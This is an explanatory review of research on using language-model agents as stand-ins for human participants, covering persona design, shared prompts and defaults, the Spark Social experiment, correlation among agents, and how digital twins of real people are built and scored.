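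Flattening is under-dispersion within an identity group, where agents that share an identity vary less in their answers than people who share it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Both answered open questions on topics such as immigration and what it is like to be a woman in America. The models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every group and measure. Across 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of five possible answer categories.

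The models also tended to portray some groups as outsiders imagine them. When GPT-4 answered as a person with impaired vision, it explained its view of immigration by saying that it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute these outsider portrayals to the training data, where text that mentions a group is often written by people outside it. They attribute flattening to the training objective, which rewards likely text and so discourages rarer views.

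Giving the persona a name such as Darnell Pierre often worked better than the label "Black man", but did not remove the problem. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's word choices more random, turned the answers into gibberish before they became as varied as human ones. When the only aim was a wide range of answers, short descriptions of hobbies, pets and favourite meals usually worked at least as well as demographic labels.

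These models date from 2023, but newer ones have the same problem. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) took pairs of demographic groups that disagree strongly in real surveys and checked whether agents playing them disagreed too. Across three kinds of task, the correlation between the human and simulated differences was at best 0.30 and sometimes negative.

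### When a model writes the personas

Flattened answers are visible in the output, but a skewed set of personas can distort an experiment before any agent answers. Li and colleagues showed how by giving models progressively more freedom to invent persona details. The most basic personas contained only facts drawn from census data. In the second version, a model added facts such as income and occupation, chosen from fixed categories. In the third, it also added subjective details such as political affiliation and leisure tastes. In the freest version, it wrote a whole description from the census facts.

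The researchers generated about a million personas with six models and had them vote in simulated US presidential elections. The plain census personas came closest to the real results. As the model wrote more of each persona, the vote moved left, and when Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the free descriptions and cast the votes for 2024, the Democrats won every state. The personas' other preferences also shifted, towards environmentally friendly cars, liberal arts degrees and *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

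A likely explanation is that the descriptions became more positive as the model added detail, often using words like "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioning hardship. One model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right instead, so researchers can't correct every simulation by shifting its results a few points in the same direction.

DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025), a summary from the Columbia University group behind the study, calls this a "blue-shift" caused by richer descriptions. The evidence does not support so broad a claim. The freer personas were richer, but a model had also written more of their content, and the experiment does not separate the effects of length and authorship. Long descriptions taken from real interviews might produce quite different results. Researchers who let a model write personas can at least set each agent's party and vote themselves, and compare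 the totals with their target population before running the experiment.

### Traits that disappear in conversation

An agent may describe itself as its persona requires but then act differently. To test for this, Mooney and colleagues first surveyed agents one at a time. Each agent rated its views on a topic from 1 to 5 and answered nine questions about how open it was to persuasion. The researchers then paired agents for a conversation, and another model scored how much they agreed, also from 1 to 5.

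At first the results looked human. Pairs with identical views averaged 3.76 for agreement and pairs with opposite views averaged 1.90. More open pairs also agreed more. The trouble appeared in finer comparisons, which the researchers illustrate with the model Gemma-3-12B:

- Two agents that both liked something scored 4.8, while two that both disliked it scored only 2.6.
- Instructing both agents to take a firm stance raised agreement between opponents by 0.20, when it should have lowered it.
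- Among pairs with opposite views, the least open agents agreed the most.

Of nine models, five passed the basic test on views and seven passed the one on openness. At most one model passed each of the four finer tests. All nine were small models with at most 12 billion parameters, so these pass rates are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. An automated judge scored every conversation and may have mistaken two agents' shared complaints for disagreement.

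Still, the study shows why a questionnaire is a poor test of a confederate. An agent that is supposed to never give way on immigration may report strong views and low openness, then concede after two polite replies from a participant. Researchers should test the agent in an argument as long as the real session, against someone trying to persuade it.

### Short personas or long ones

A short persona is easier to control. If a persona has five statements, a researcher can change one and know exactly what changed, and another team can copy the text exactly. A short persona is also cheaper, because the software resends it at every turn. Over 5,000 turns, a persona of 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) adds 10 million tokens of input, compared with 250,000 for a persona of 50 tokens.

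Agents with short personas can also make more accurate predictions than agents with detailed ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked agents to predict whether companies' social media posts would get high or low engagement. Agents given only an age and a gender were right 61.8% of the time, while agents given detailed customer profiles were right 50.7% to 52.7% of the time. They also found that adding attributes made the model's numerical representations of the personas more alike. In one version of Qwen, the average distance between two personas fell from 14.38 to 5.90. However, predicting engagement is very different from holding a conversation, and distances inside a model don't show whether readers could tell two agents apart.

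In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), removing demographics and personality traits from the persona had no consistent effect on how closely the agents' final opinions matched people's. For one model, removing demographics alone made the match worse, but removing personality traits as well made it better.

The case for long personas is strongest when the detail comes from real people or is relevant to the task. Park's interview-based agents are the best-known example. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* cites earlier evidence that even invented backstories help a model stay in persona better when they are longer, and improve its accuracy on a test of social attitudes. That earlier work used pretrained models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. This may explain part of the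 disagreement, since Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that personas became alike much faster in assistant models than in their pretrained versions.

What a persona prompt includes probably matters more than its length. *Is He Extroverted?* (2026) focuses on missing information, and tests whether models can identify details that a persona lacks but that would change the character's choices. A sensible starting point for a confederate is the few facts the experiment needs, plus instructions on style and when to reply. Further biography should have a purpose, such as answering questions participants are likely to ask.

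### Checks before use

Even the format of a persona can change how agents behave. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. GPT-5.2 agents given the same strategic persona cooperated 98.2% of the time when it was written in a plain format and 23.0% of the time when it was written in a descriptive one. The largest difference between formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 for DeepSeek.

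The same team also simulated a social network of 100 agents and wrote the personas either as bullet points or as prose. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, with both formats 99.7% of the time, but chose the same target only 55.1% of the time. With prose, they engaged more with agents from other opinion groups, a change that counts of posts and replies would not have shown.

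Three inexpensive checks can catch many of these problems, and researchers can run them with agents alone before recruiting anyone.

One way to test a persona prompt is to replace the persona with "a person", or with someone from a different background, while keeping the model, topic and feed the same. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, the original persona probably isn't affecting it. If the persona turns a conversation about computers into one about the agent's identity, it is a caricature. Running the same persona on a second model shows how much of the character came from the first model.

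The next step is to shorten the persona prompt by deleting one statement at a time, and to measure behaviour as well as questionnaire answers. Michailidis and colleagues would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the questionnaire's warmth ratings alone, because removing the love and hate statements corrected those ratings but left the network as divided as before.

The final step is to rephrase the persona prompt, by turning a list into prose and reordering the facts. Each version should be run many times, since a single pair of runs can differ by chance. Ye and colleagues used 30 runs per version. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that paraphrasing barely altered the distances between personas inside two models, but this does not rule out a change in behaviour, because the personas could all become less cooperative while staying the same distance apart.

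The meaning of a changed result depends on the check. Deleting an agent's party affiliation changes who the agent is, so a different result may only show which kind of person the finding applies to. Changing bullet points to prose leaves the person the same, so if that reverses the finding, the finding depends on an arbitrary formatting choice. In an earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the same team argued that stronger claims need stronger checks, and that policy advice needs more than an exploratory study does. A quick read-through and a few trial conversations are enough for an agent that only fills space in a feed, while a simulation meant to show why networks polarize needs all three checks on several models.

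## The instructions and defaults that all agents share

Every agent runs on the same model, receives the same platform instructions and chooses from the same few actions, however its persona is written. A badly written instruction in the default template therefore changes the whole feed, while a badly written persona produces only one odd agent. Adding more agents does not dilute the effect of a bad instruction, because they receive it too.

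| Layer | What it governs | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Tone, range of answers, readiness to agree | The company that trained it |
| Base prompt | How every agent writes and what it may say | The platform's developers |
| Action list and routine | What an agent can do, and in what order | The platform's developers |
| Settings | Randomness of wording, memory, length of the feed | The researcher, or nobody if the defaults stay |
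| Persona prompt | One agent's traits, views and style | The researcher |

### Habits from training

Companies train chat models to be helpful assistants, and a persona prompt only partly hides the habits this training produces. People in conversation are often vague, stubborn or off topic. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), chat models don't reflect such behaviour well, and models without the assistant training capture the diversity of human language better.

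Chat models also react mildly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Introvert*, asked 200 people and 200 agents how they would respond to five social slights, such as learning that a close friend had held a party without inviting them. On most questions, the agents' ratings covered a narrower range than people's and included fewer extreme answers. A persona meant to make an agent act like a bully or a furious voter has to overcome this mildness.

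In several earlier simulations, groups of agents also drifted towards consensus. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) tested whether this happens with every model. They gave each of ten agents a one-sentence persona and a starting position on subsidies for electric cars, from −1 (against) to 1 (for). In each of 20 rounds, every agent read the previous round's statements, wrote its own and answered the same six survey questions. All ten agents ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the procedure for each of six models.

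Disagreement, measured as the standard deviation of the agents' positions, started at 0.47. It fell to 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.12 with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only to 0.34 with GPT-4.1 and 0.36 with Claude Sonnet 5.

Persuasion doesn't explain all of this. When Claude Opus 5 agents answered the survey for 20 rounds without any discussion, their disagreement still fell to 0.14, close to the 0.16 reached with discussion. They seem to have moved towards similar answers because they share a model. Without discussion, disagreement among GPT-4.1 agents rose to 0.60.

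Firmer personas helped, but not with every model. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues wrote ten personas committed to one side or the other. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its side in all five models tested. With discussion, only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents ended on the side where they began, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents remained in two separate groups. A confederate that keeps its position on one model may therefore change it on another, so researchers who change the model need to retest their agents. The study had no human groups for comparison and ran each setting only three to five times, so it doesn't show which model's agents converge by a realistic amount.

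### The base prompt beneath the persona

In VIRENA, the research platform by Hoes and colleagues, a researcher creates an agent by writing a persona and then setting its behaviour to "Human" or "Bot". This setting adds a base prompt that makes the agent write like either a typical user or an openly artificial account, and the persona goes on top of that prompt.

The garden-centre manager might write "diesel's up again, third time this month" when the switch is set to "Human", and a tidy paragraph about fuel costs for small businesses when it is set to "Bot", even though her age, politics and business are the same in both.

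The switch is convenient for studying how people respond to obviously artificial accounts, but it probably changes several things at once, such as length, warmth and grammar. If participants trust the "Bot" version less, the reason may be that they object to machines or that they dislike stiff writing. To study the effect of knowing that an account is artificial, a researcher would do better to keep the base prompt constant and change only the profile label.

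A base prompt can also contain defaults written for other purposes. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, comes with a character file that encourages an agent to have opinions, allows it to disagree and discourages pleasantries. These instructions may suit a personal assistant, but they could ruin a study of how courtesy spreads.

Even a very short template makes agents alike. In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026), the template for writing posts gives the topic and the strength of the user's opinion from 0 to 100, then asks for one to three sentences in a matching tone. As a result, all users write posts of similar length. The researchers checked the template by putting extremely positive users together and confirming that they did not quickly become neutral or negative. Any such shift would have come from the model or the template, since nobody in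 the group disagreed.

Some templates also prescribe how an agent should reason. Zhang and colleagues had agents interpret the social cues in a discussion, set a goal and weigh possible responses before acting, and added a memory guided by emotion. In simulations of real Reddit discussions, these changes roughly halved the gap between the agents' average opinion and the users', from 0.108 to 0.052. The gap in the spread of opinions barely changed, from 0.087 to 0.082. A shared way of reasoning can make the typical agent more realistic without making agents differ more from one another.

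### Actions, routines and settings

An agent can take only the actions on its list. In the social network simulated by Ye and colleagues, an active agent could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Without the option of silence, every active agent would have to contribute, and the simulation would leave out the many people who only read.

The routine that leads an agent through these actions can also matter. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, each agent downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and works through it. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) recovered archived versions of the site's instruction files and compared activity before and after six changes. They conclude that hard limits change agents' behaviour but advice mostly doesn't.

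The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. After Moltbook limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day, their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. That is far below the limit, so something else must have contributed. The largest drop in posting, 48%, followed a redesign that included advice not to post just because some time had passed. After upvoting became an explicit step in the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. Each change reached the whole site at once, so there was no comparison group.

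A default in the instruction files may have had a clearer effect. Every posting example in them used the community called "general", and 63.4% of all posts went there. Much of this was automated cryptocurrency spam, but without the spam "general" would still have held about 23% of posts, a large share for one of 5,400 communities.

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) had more control. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week and changed one layer at a time.

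| What the researchers changed | Average words per post or comment | Question marks per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 92 | 7.8 |
| Persona | 9 to 261 | 0 to 23.4 |
| Model | 96 to 216 | 0 to 2.6 |
| Rules and memory | 66 to 93 | 5.0 to 18.6 |

Wilson and colleagues found that the persona had the widest effect, whereas the model mattered more in the simulations by Roytburg and Ippolito. Wilson and colleagues wrote deliberately extreme personas, including one that spoke rarely, and studied the agents' own writing. Roytburg and Ippolito counted the comments that agents received from others.

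Wilson and colleagues used only one agent per setting, so chance may explain some of the differences. The results for memory, for example, are inconsistent. When agents had to check every action before taking it, the one without memory visited 11 communities and the one with memory visited 4. When agents could act freely, the one without memory visited 5 and the one with memory visited 8. The researchers suggest that an agent without memory explores more because it forms no attachments, but this fits only the agents that had to check their actions.

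Raising the temperature has limited value as a way to make agents differ. It adds randomness around whatever the other layers make likely, but doesn't give an agent a different point of view. In a simulated technology forum, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared temperatures of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and found little change except 15.5% more posts per user at the lowest. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found, much as Wang and colleagues did, that higher temperatures widened the spread of answers but often made the output unusable.

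### What one instruction did on Spark Social

The experiment on Spark Social shows how much can depend on a single line in the default template. Neubrander and colleagues wanted to know whether a platform can make people more curious, and randomly assigned their 2,282 participants to three versions of the app:

- The control version asked "What's on your mind?" and had an ordinary like button.
- The "norms" version looked the same inside, but its introduction called the app Curio, showed a logo shaped like a question mark and encouraged people to ask questions.
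- The "norms and interface" version added a box that asked "What are you curious about?" and replaced the like button with a light bulb labelled "Thought-provoking".

The six agents in each 15-minute session ran on GPT-4-turbo. The cast was the same in every version and included a climate scientist, a vegan student and a Republican tax accountant.

| | Control | Norms | Norms and interface |
|---|---|---|---|
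| Posts with a question mark | 52% | 74.7% | 79% |
| Comments with a question mark | 9.8% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Average toxicity of posts (0 to 1) | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| Comments per person | 4.64 | 4.11 | 4.08 |

Both curiosity versions clearly led people to ask more questions in their posts. This was partly compliance, since participants had just read an instruction to ask questions. But their posts also scored higher on an automated measure of curiosity, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of question marks.

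The other effects were small or not statistically significant. Toxicity fell slightly in posts, from an already low level, and did not change significantly in comments. On average, participants wrote about half a comment fewer, although the researchers had predicted an increase. Total writing time, enjoyment of the app and changes in intellectual humility did not differ significantly between versions. Participants rated their intellectual humility by judging how well statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong" described them.

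In all three versions, the agents were instructed to ask questions, and all nine fixed posts in each feed contained a question. The agents wrote 35,657 posts and 90,661 comments, while people wrote 2,470 posts and 8,535 comments. Agents therefore produced 92% of the contributions, and even the control group saw questions throughout its 15 minutes.

Neubrander and colleagues say that this raised the control group's rate of 52%. They suggest that their estimates could be conservative as a result, because people who already ask many questions have less room to ask more.

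That would be a serious concern with a baseline near 100%, but 52% leaves plenty of room. In the raw percentages, the "norms and interface" version multiplied the odds of a question by about 3.5. (The published model gives 7.7, because it estimates the change for a given person instead of the whole group.) Suppose the odds always rose by a factor of 3.5:

| Posts with a question, control | Posts with a question, treated | Gain |
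|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 18 points |
| 52% | 79% | 27 points |
| 90% | 97% | 7 points |

The gain is smaller at 90%, as expected from the ceiling argument, but it is also smaller at 10%. The same intervention could therefore add fewer questions on a platform where questions are rare than it did on Spark Social, even if it worked equally well on this scale.

The same introduction might also have little effect on a feed full of flat assertions, where a newcomer who asks a question would stand out. Participants in the curiosity versions read that people on this app ask questions, and then saw a feed in which everyone did. They had examples to copy and could see that questions got answers.

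The instruction may have enlarged the effect on posts but hidden an effect on comments. The share of comments containing a question mark had ample room to rise, but it stayed at only about 10% in every version. Neubrander and colleagues suggest that commenters were answering questions instead of posing new ones. If the agents had made statements, curious participants might have asked about them in the comments.

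The experiment cannot show whether the shared instruction changed the curiosity prompt's effect, because every version used agents that ask questions. A follow-up could give half the participants in each version agents that make statements instead. If the prompt raised question-asking by a similar amount with both kinds of agents, the shared instruction would matter little. Until then, the result is solid evidence that the prompt works in a feed full of questions, but much weaker evidence of how large its effect would be elsewhere.

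### Why thirty agents may amount to two

Spark Social already used nearly 13,700 agent accounts, six in each feed, all with the same model and the same instruction to ask questions. Ten times as many participants would have given a more precise estimate for that kind of feed, but no information about other kinds.

Survey researchers face a similar problem when they interview many people from one village, whose answers tend to be alike. They use a formula to calculate how many independent people would provide as much information as the sample, and it applies to agents too. In the formula, n is the number of agents and r is the average correlation between the answers of any two. An r of 0 means one agent's answer gives no clue to another's, and an r of 1 means their answers always rise and fall together.

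When the answers are independent, the variance of their average is the variance of one answer divided by n. Correlation multiplies that figure by 1 + (n − 1)r. The number of independent agents whose average would be equally precise is therefore:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If 30 agents have a correlation (r) of 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. Since 30 ÷ 15.5 is about 1.9, the 30 agents provide about as much variety as two independent ones. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

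| Correlation | 6 agents | 30 agents | 300 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 30 | 300 | None |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but researchers have measured similar values in other tasks. Five models that classified software packages had a correlation of about 0.52 in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth about two independent judges.

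Contact between agents can reduce the number further. In Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 30 agents that debated hard multiple-choice questions produced no more variety than one agent. On open-ended maths problems, 30 agents produced as much variety as about six when they did not see one another's answers to the problem, but only as much as 1.8 when they debated. Most of these models were small, and exam questions have right answers, so agents that answer correctly will agree. Agents discussing politics may well vary more.

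Studies of Moltbook disagree about how alike its agents are and whether interaction makes them more so. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that over a third of messages in the site's first three and a half days were exact copies of viral templates. According to *MoltNet* (2026), agents moved away from their stated personas as they interacted and adopted the norms of their communities. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the site remained diverse and that direct interaction did not make agents more alike. Agents built from one template are likely to vary less than Moltbook's, which have many different owners and instructions.

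Text similarity is a poor substitute for measuring the correlation in a particular experiment. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 25 models and found that they often gave nearly the same answers to open-ended questions. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues replied that two answers to the same question score as similar on such measures even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas passed the original study's threshold for sameness. Pairs from the original study passed it two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of the similarity.

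A researcher could instead record what each agent does across many topics, such as which side it takes, and correlate the agents' records. This need not take many agents, since Bertalanič and Fortuna found that pilots with at most five predicted the effective number for 30 fairly well.

### Adding variety, and what it costs

Using several models is the most direct remedy, and the only one that raised the limit in Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had up to 15 models write comments on the same YouTube video. In one version, they also gave each model a description of one way that real commenters had discussed the video, such as technical comparisons or in-jokes. This combination came closer than a single model to the diversity of human comments, but did not match it.

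The drawback of mixing models is that participants may react to the mixture in ways the researcher did not plan. In the simulations by Roytburg and Ippolito, agents that ran on gpt-oss-20b drew 1.42 times their fair share of comments. Their advantage grew with the number of models, from 48% more comments than chance would predict with three models to 93% more with four. A researcher who adds models for variety could end up with a conversation in which agents running on one model get most of the attention.

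Varying the template is easier. Some agents could ask questions while others make statements, and some could write a line while others write a paragraph. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changes to the prompt reliably increased the diversity of answers. But each new wording can have side effects, as the persona formats tested by Ye and colleagues did. The safest approach is to write the versions in advance and assign them to agents at random, in the same proportions in every condition. If the Spark Social researchers had done this with the instruction to ask questions, some feeds would have had one questioning agent and others five, and they could have checked whether the effect of the curiosity prompt depended on the number of questioning agents.

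Real posts contain slang, mistakes and subjects that a template author would not think of. Software can retrieve a different selection for each agent and add it to the prompt as examples, or place the posts directly in the feed. Hoes and colleagues plan to let VIRENA users import real content, but the platform does not yet offer this. Real posts also contain insults, false claims and references to old news, and a researcher who filters these out loses some of the realism. Tripto and colleagues, for example, removed toxic comments from their human sample, so even their benchmark was less toxic than YouTube. If each agent retrieves its own examples, the examples may also differ by accident between conditions.

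How much control a researcher should give up depends on what the agents are for. Using a single template and model is hard to justify for stand-ins, but a researcher using confederates may reasonably keep one template for the main experiment. In that case, it would be better to spend money on a smaller repeat of the experiment with a different base prompt than on twice as many agents.

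## Building digital twins of real participants

Researchers build digital twins of the people in a particular study so that the agents differ from one another in the same ways those people do. Mixing models and templates also makes agents differ, but not in those ways.

Information about each person usually comes from a survey, an interview or past posts, and the simplest way to use it is to paste it into the prompt. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, told the model to answer as the person described, stay consistent with that person's earlier answers, and allow for human uncertainty and bias. The prompt then listed those answers and the new questions. If the model skipped a question or chose a number outside the scale, the software sent the request again.

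The alternative is to fine-tune the model by training it further on people's answers or posts. This can teach a model how someone writes without teaching it what they would say. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager and colleagues (2026) had models predict users' comments in settings with little training data. Fine-tuning brought the length and sentence structure closer to the real comments but made the content worse, so a researcher who judges such a twin by reading a few of its comments may overestimate its accuracy. Fine-tuning also made written biographies of the users redundant, because the models could infer what they needed from past behaviour.

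Fine-tuning on survey answers has not helped much either. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 this way, it did no better than the ordinary model with the answers in its prompt, and it followed formatting instructions less reliably.

Researchers test a twin by withholding some of the person's answers from the prompt and the training data, then comparing them with the twin's answers. The choice of which answers to withhold can determine the result. If the prompt says that someone voted Republican, almost any model will do well at predicting which party they trust on taxes. Predicting their answers in a new study on an unrelated topic is much harder. For a social media experiment, the best answers to withhold are reactions to posts, because the twins will have to predict those in the experiment.

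### Interviews and questionnaires

The two best-known sets of twins use very different data. Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with each participant for two hours. Each twin's prompt includes the full transcript, which is about 6,500 words long.

The 2024 preprint reported that twins matched people's General Social Survey answers 85% as well as those people reproduced their own answers. *Synthetic Personalities* updates this to 83% for twins built from the interview alone and 86% for twins that also had survey answers, compared with 74% for agents that had only demographic facts. The twins scored 80% on a personality test and 66% on economic games, so they were better at reporting attitudes than at making choices.

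Olivier Toubia and colleagues built Twin-2K-500 (2025), a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered over 500 questions in four sittings, which took 145 minutes in total on average. More than half of the questions (279) came from personality tests. The rest covered demographics, reasoning ability, economic preferences, common biases in judgement, and prices, but no category was about social media.

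The fourth sitting repeated some earlier questions, which shows how consistently people answer. Peng and colleagues report that the twins' accuracy on held-out questions was about 0.72, or 88% of the participants' accuracy in matching their own earlier answers. That implies the participants scored about 0.82.

An interview captures people's reasons in their own words, including things nobody thought to ask about, but questionnaire answers are easier to compare across people and to share. Park's transcripts are not public, so outsiders can't check how closely the interviews overlapped with the questions later used to test the twins. Most independent evidence about twins therefore comes from Twin-2K-500.

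### Four ways to score a twin

Suppose five people say how likely they are to share an article, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely), and two teams build digital twins of them.

| Person | Own answer | Team A's twin | Team B's twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Cara | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Ella | 6 | 4 | 7 |

Researchers commonly use four measures to compare such answers:

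- Accuracy is 1 − (average error ÷ range of the scale). The range here is 7 − 1 = 6. Team A's errors are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.4, so its accuracy is 1 − 1.4 ÷ 6 = 0.77.
- Correlation shows whether people who give higher answers have twins that give higher answers. It is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none.
- The difference of means is the gap between the twins' average and the people's, divided by the standard deviation of the people's answers.
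- The ratio of spreads is the standard deviation of the twins' answers divided by that of the people's. A ratio below 1 indicates under-dispersion.

| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Correlation | 0 | 1 |
| Difference of means | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Ratio of spreads | 0.28 | 1 |

Team A's twins contain no information about who is more likely to share the article, even though their accuracy looks respectable. Ana gave the lowest answer and Ella the highest, but their twins both gave the same answer. A program that answered 4 for everybody would have an accuracy of 0.80, higher than Team A's, without using any information about the participants. When most people answer near the middle of a scale, a guess near the middle will be close for most of them.

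Team B's twins all score one point too high, but they rank the five people in the right order, so they would be better for deciding whom to invite to a study of frequent sharers. Team A's twins would give a better estimate of the average, which they miss by only 0.2 points. However, a simulated social network made up of Team A's twins would be unrealistic, because it would have nobody who refuses to share the article or is keen to share it.

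Published scores can be hard to compare because researchers calculate them differently. Park and colleagues divide a twin's accuracy by how consistently the person repeats their own answers, which raises every score. They also calculate correlation across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculate it across people for each question. Correlating across questions tends to produce much higher numbers because people share many of the same preferences. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that they love their family than that they enjoy queueing, so even a stranger's twin would match that pattern.

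### The Columbia mega-study

Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, ran the largest test of digital twins so far. They invited people from Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and asked their twins the same questions. 1,784 people took part, and the researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance. They also tested agents given less information about each person.

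| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers and no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with the model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full profile of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers score 0.629. People score about 0.82 against their own earlier answers, which is a natural ceiling, although that figure comes from the original questionnaire and might differ for the new studies. On a scale where random guessing is 0 and that ceiling is 100, the twins score about 63, and the model scores 56 without any information about the person. The full profile gives no statistically significant gain in accuracy over 14 demographic facts.

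The full profile improves the correlation, but from a low level. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.197 means that comparing the twins of two randomly chosen participants correctly predicts which person will give the higher answer about 56% of the time. With demographic facts alone, the figure is about 55%.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes (93.9%), even though each prompt included hundreds of the real participant's answers.

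Group averages were off too, by 0.352 standard deviations for the typical outcome. The average of a random sample of n people is usually off by about 1/√n standard deviations, so the twins were about as accurate as a sample of 1 ÷ 0.352² ≈ 8 people. (Peng and colleagues round this to ten.) Recruiting more people reduces a sample's error, but adding more twins won't help because they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

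The model's limitations may explain some of this. The main results come from GPT-4.1, and although GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better, the stronger models of late 2026 might. But a second comparison suggests that the profiles are a large part of the problem. Peng and colleagues gave the same profiles to XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and trained it on other participants' answers to each new question. Even when trained on data from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Answers to 500 general questions may not reveal much about how someone will respond to a particular news story or job advertisement.

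Twins look much better when they are tested on questions that resemble the ones in their profiles. *Synthetic Personalities* built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for four decades, and tested them on 183 other questions from the same panel. The highest accuracy was 0.788, with the model Gemma 4, and the highest correlation was 0.59, with Qwen 3. At a correlation of 0.59, comparing two people's twins would correctly identify which person gave the higher answer about 70% of the time.

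The same work compared ways of writing the prompt. When the prompt included all the available information, a raw list of past questions and answers gave higher accuracy than a written summary of the person. Letting the model reason before it answered improved the correlation but not the accuracy. Including more questions helped, but the gains shrank after the first three quarters.

I suspect the panel twins did better partly because someone's job and household are good predictors of their other answers about work and home life.

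### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identify five kinds of error in the twins, two of which concern a lack of individuality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average twin's answer differed by 0.252 from its person's answer but by only 0.175 from that of an agent with no information about anyone, which they call insufficient individuation. The twin was even closer, at 0.132, to an agent that knew only the person's demographics, and they take this as a sign of stereotyping.

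In one example of stereotyping, from the study on hidden fees, liberal participants supported regulating such fees more than conservatives did, and their twins exaggerated that support. *Green Bots versus Red Bots* (Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in model-written political personas, which captured the parties' broad positions but understated the disagreements within each party.

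The third distortion is representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. This is a problem for research on polarization, where people with strong views often matter most.

Twins also had ideological biases. They expressed more trust in other people than the real participants did, and objected less to hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. A researcher who used twins to test a new recommendation algorithm might wrongly conclude that users would welcome it, because the twins' favorable responses reflected the model's bias.

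The last distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins correctly answered factual questions that their originals got wrong, and they more often reported choosing what to watch online with future recommendations in mind. Some of the twins' mistakes seem to come from the research literature. In a classic experiment, more people agree to donate their organs when donation is the default. The human participants did not show this effect, but their twins showed it strongly. In a newer experiment on green energy, the default affected the human participants but not their twins. The model's training data probably covered organ donation defaults much more often than green energy defaults.

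### Twins and the news

Two of the 19 studies asked people what they would share on social media, which makes them the most relevant ones for simulated feeds.

In the first study, 1,003 people and their twins rated how likely they were to share 16 entertaining headlines, half of them true and half false. Beforehand, some judged the accuracy of two other headlines, and some answered a question about the importance of sharing only accurate content. Earlier research on political headlines had found that such nudges make people more selective about what they share.

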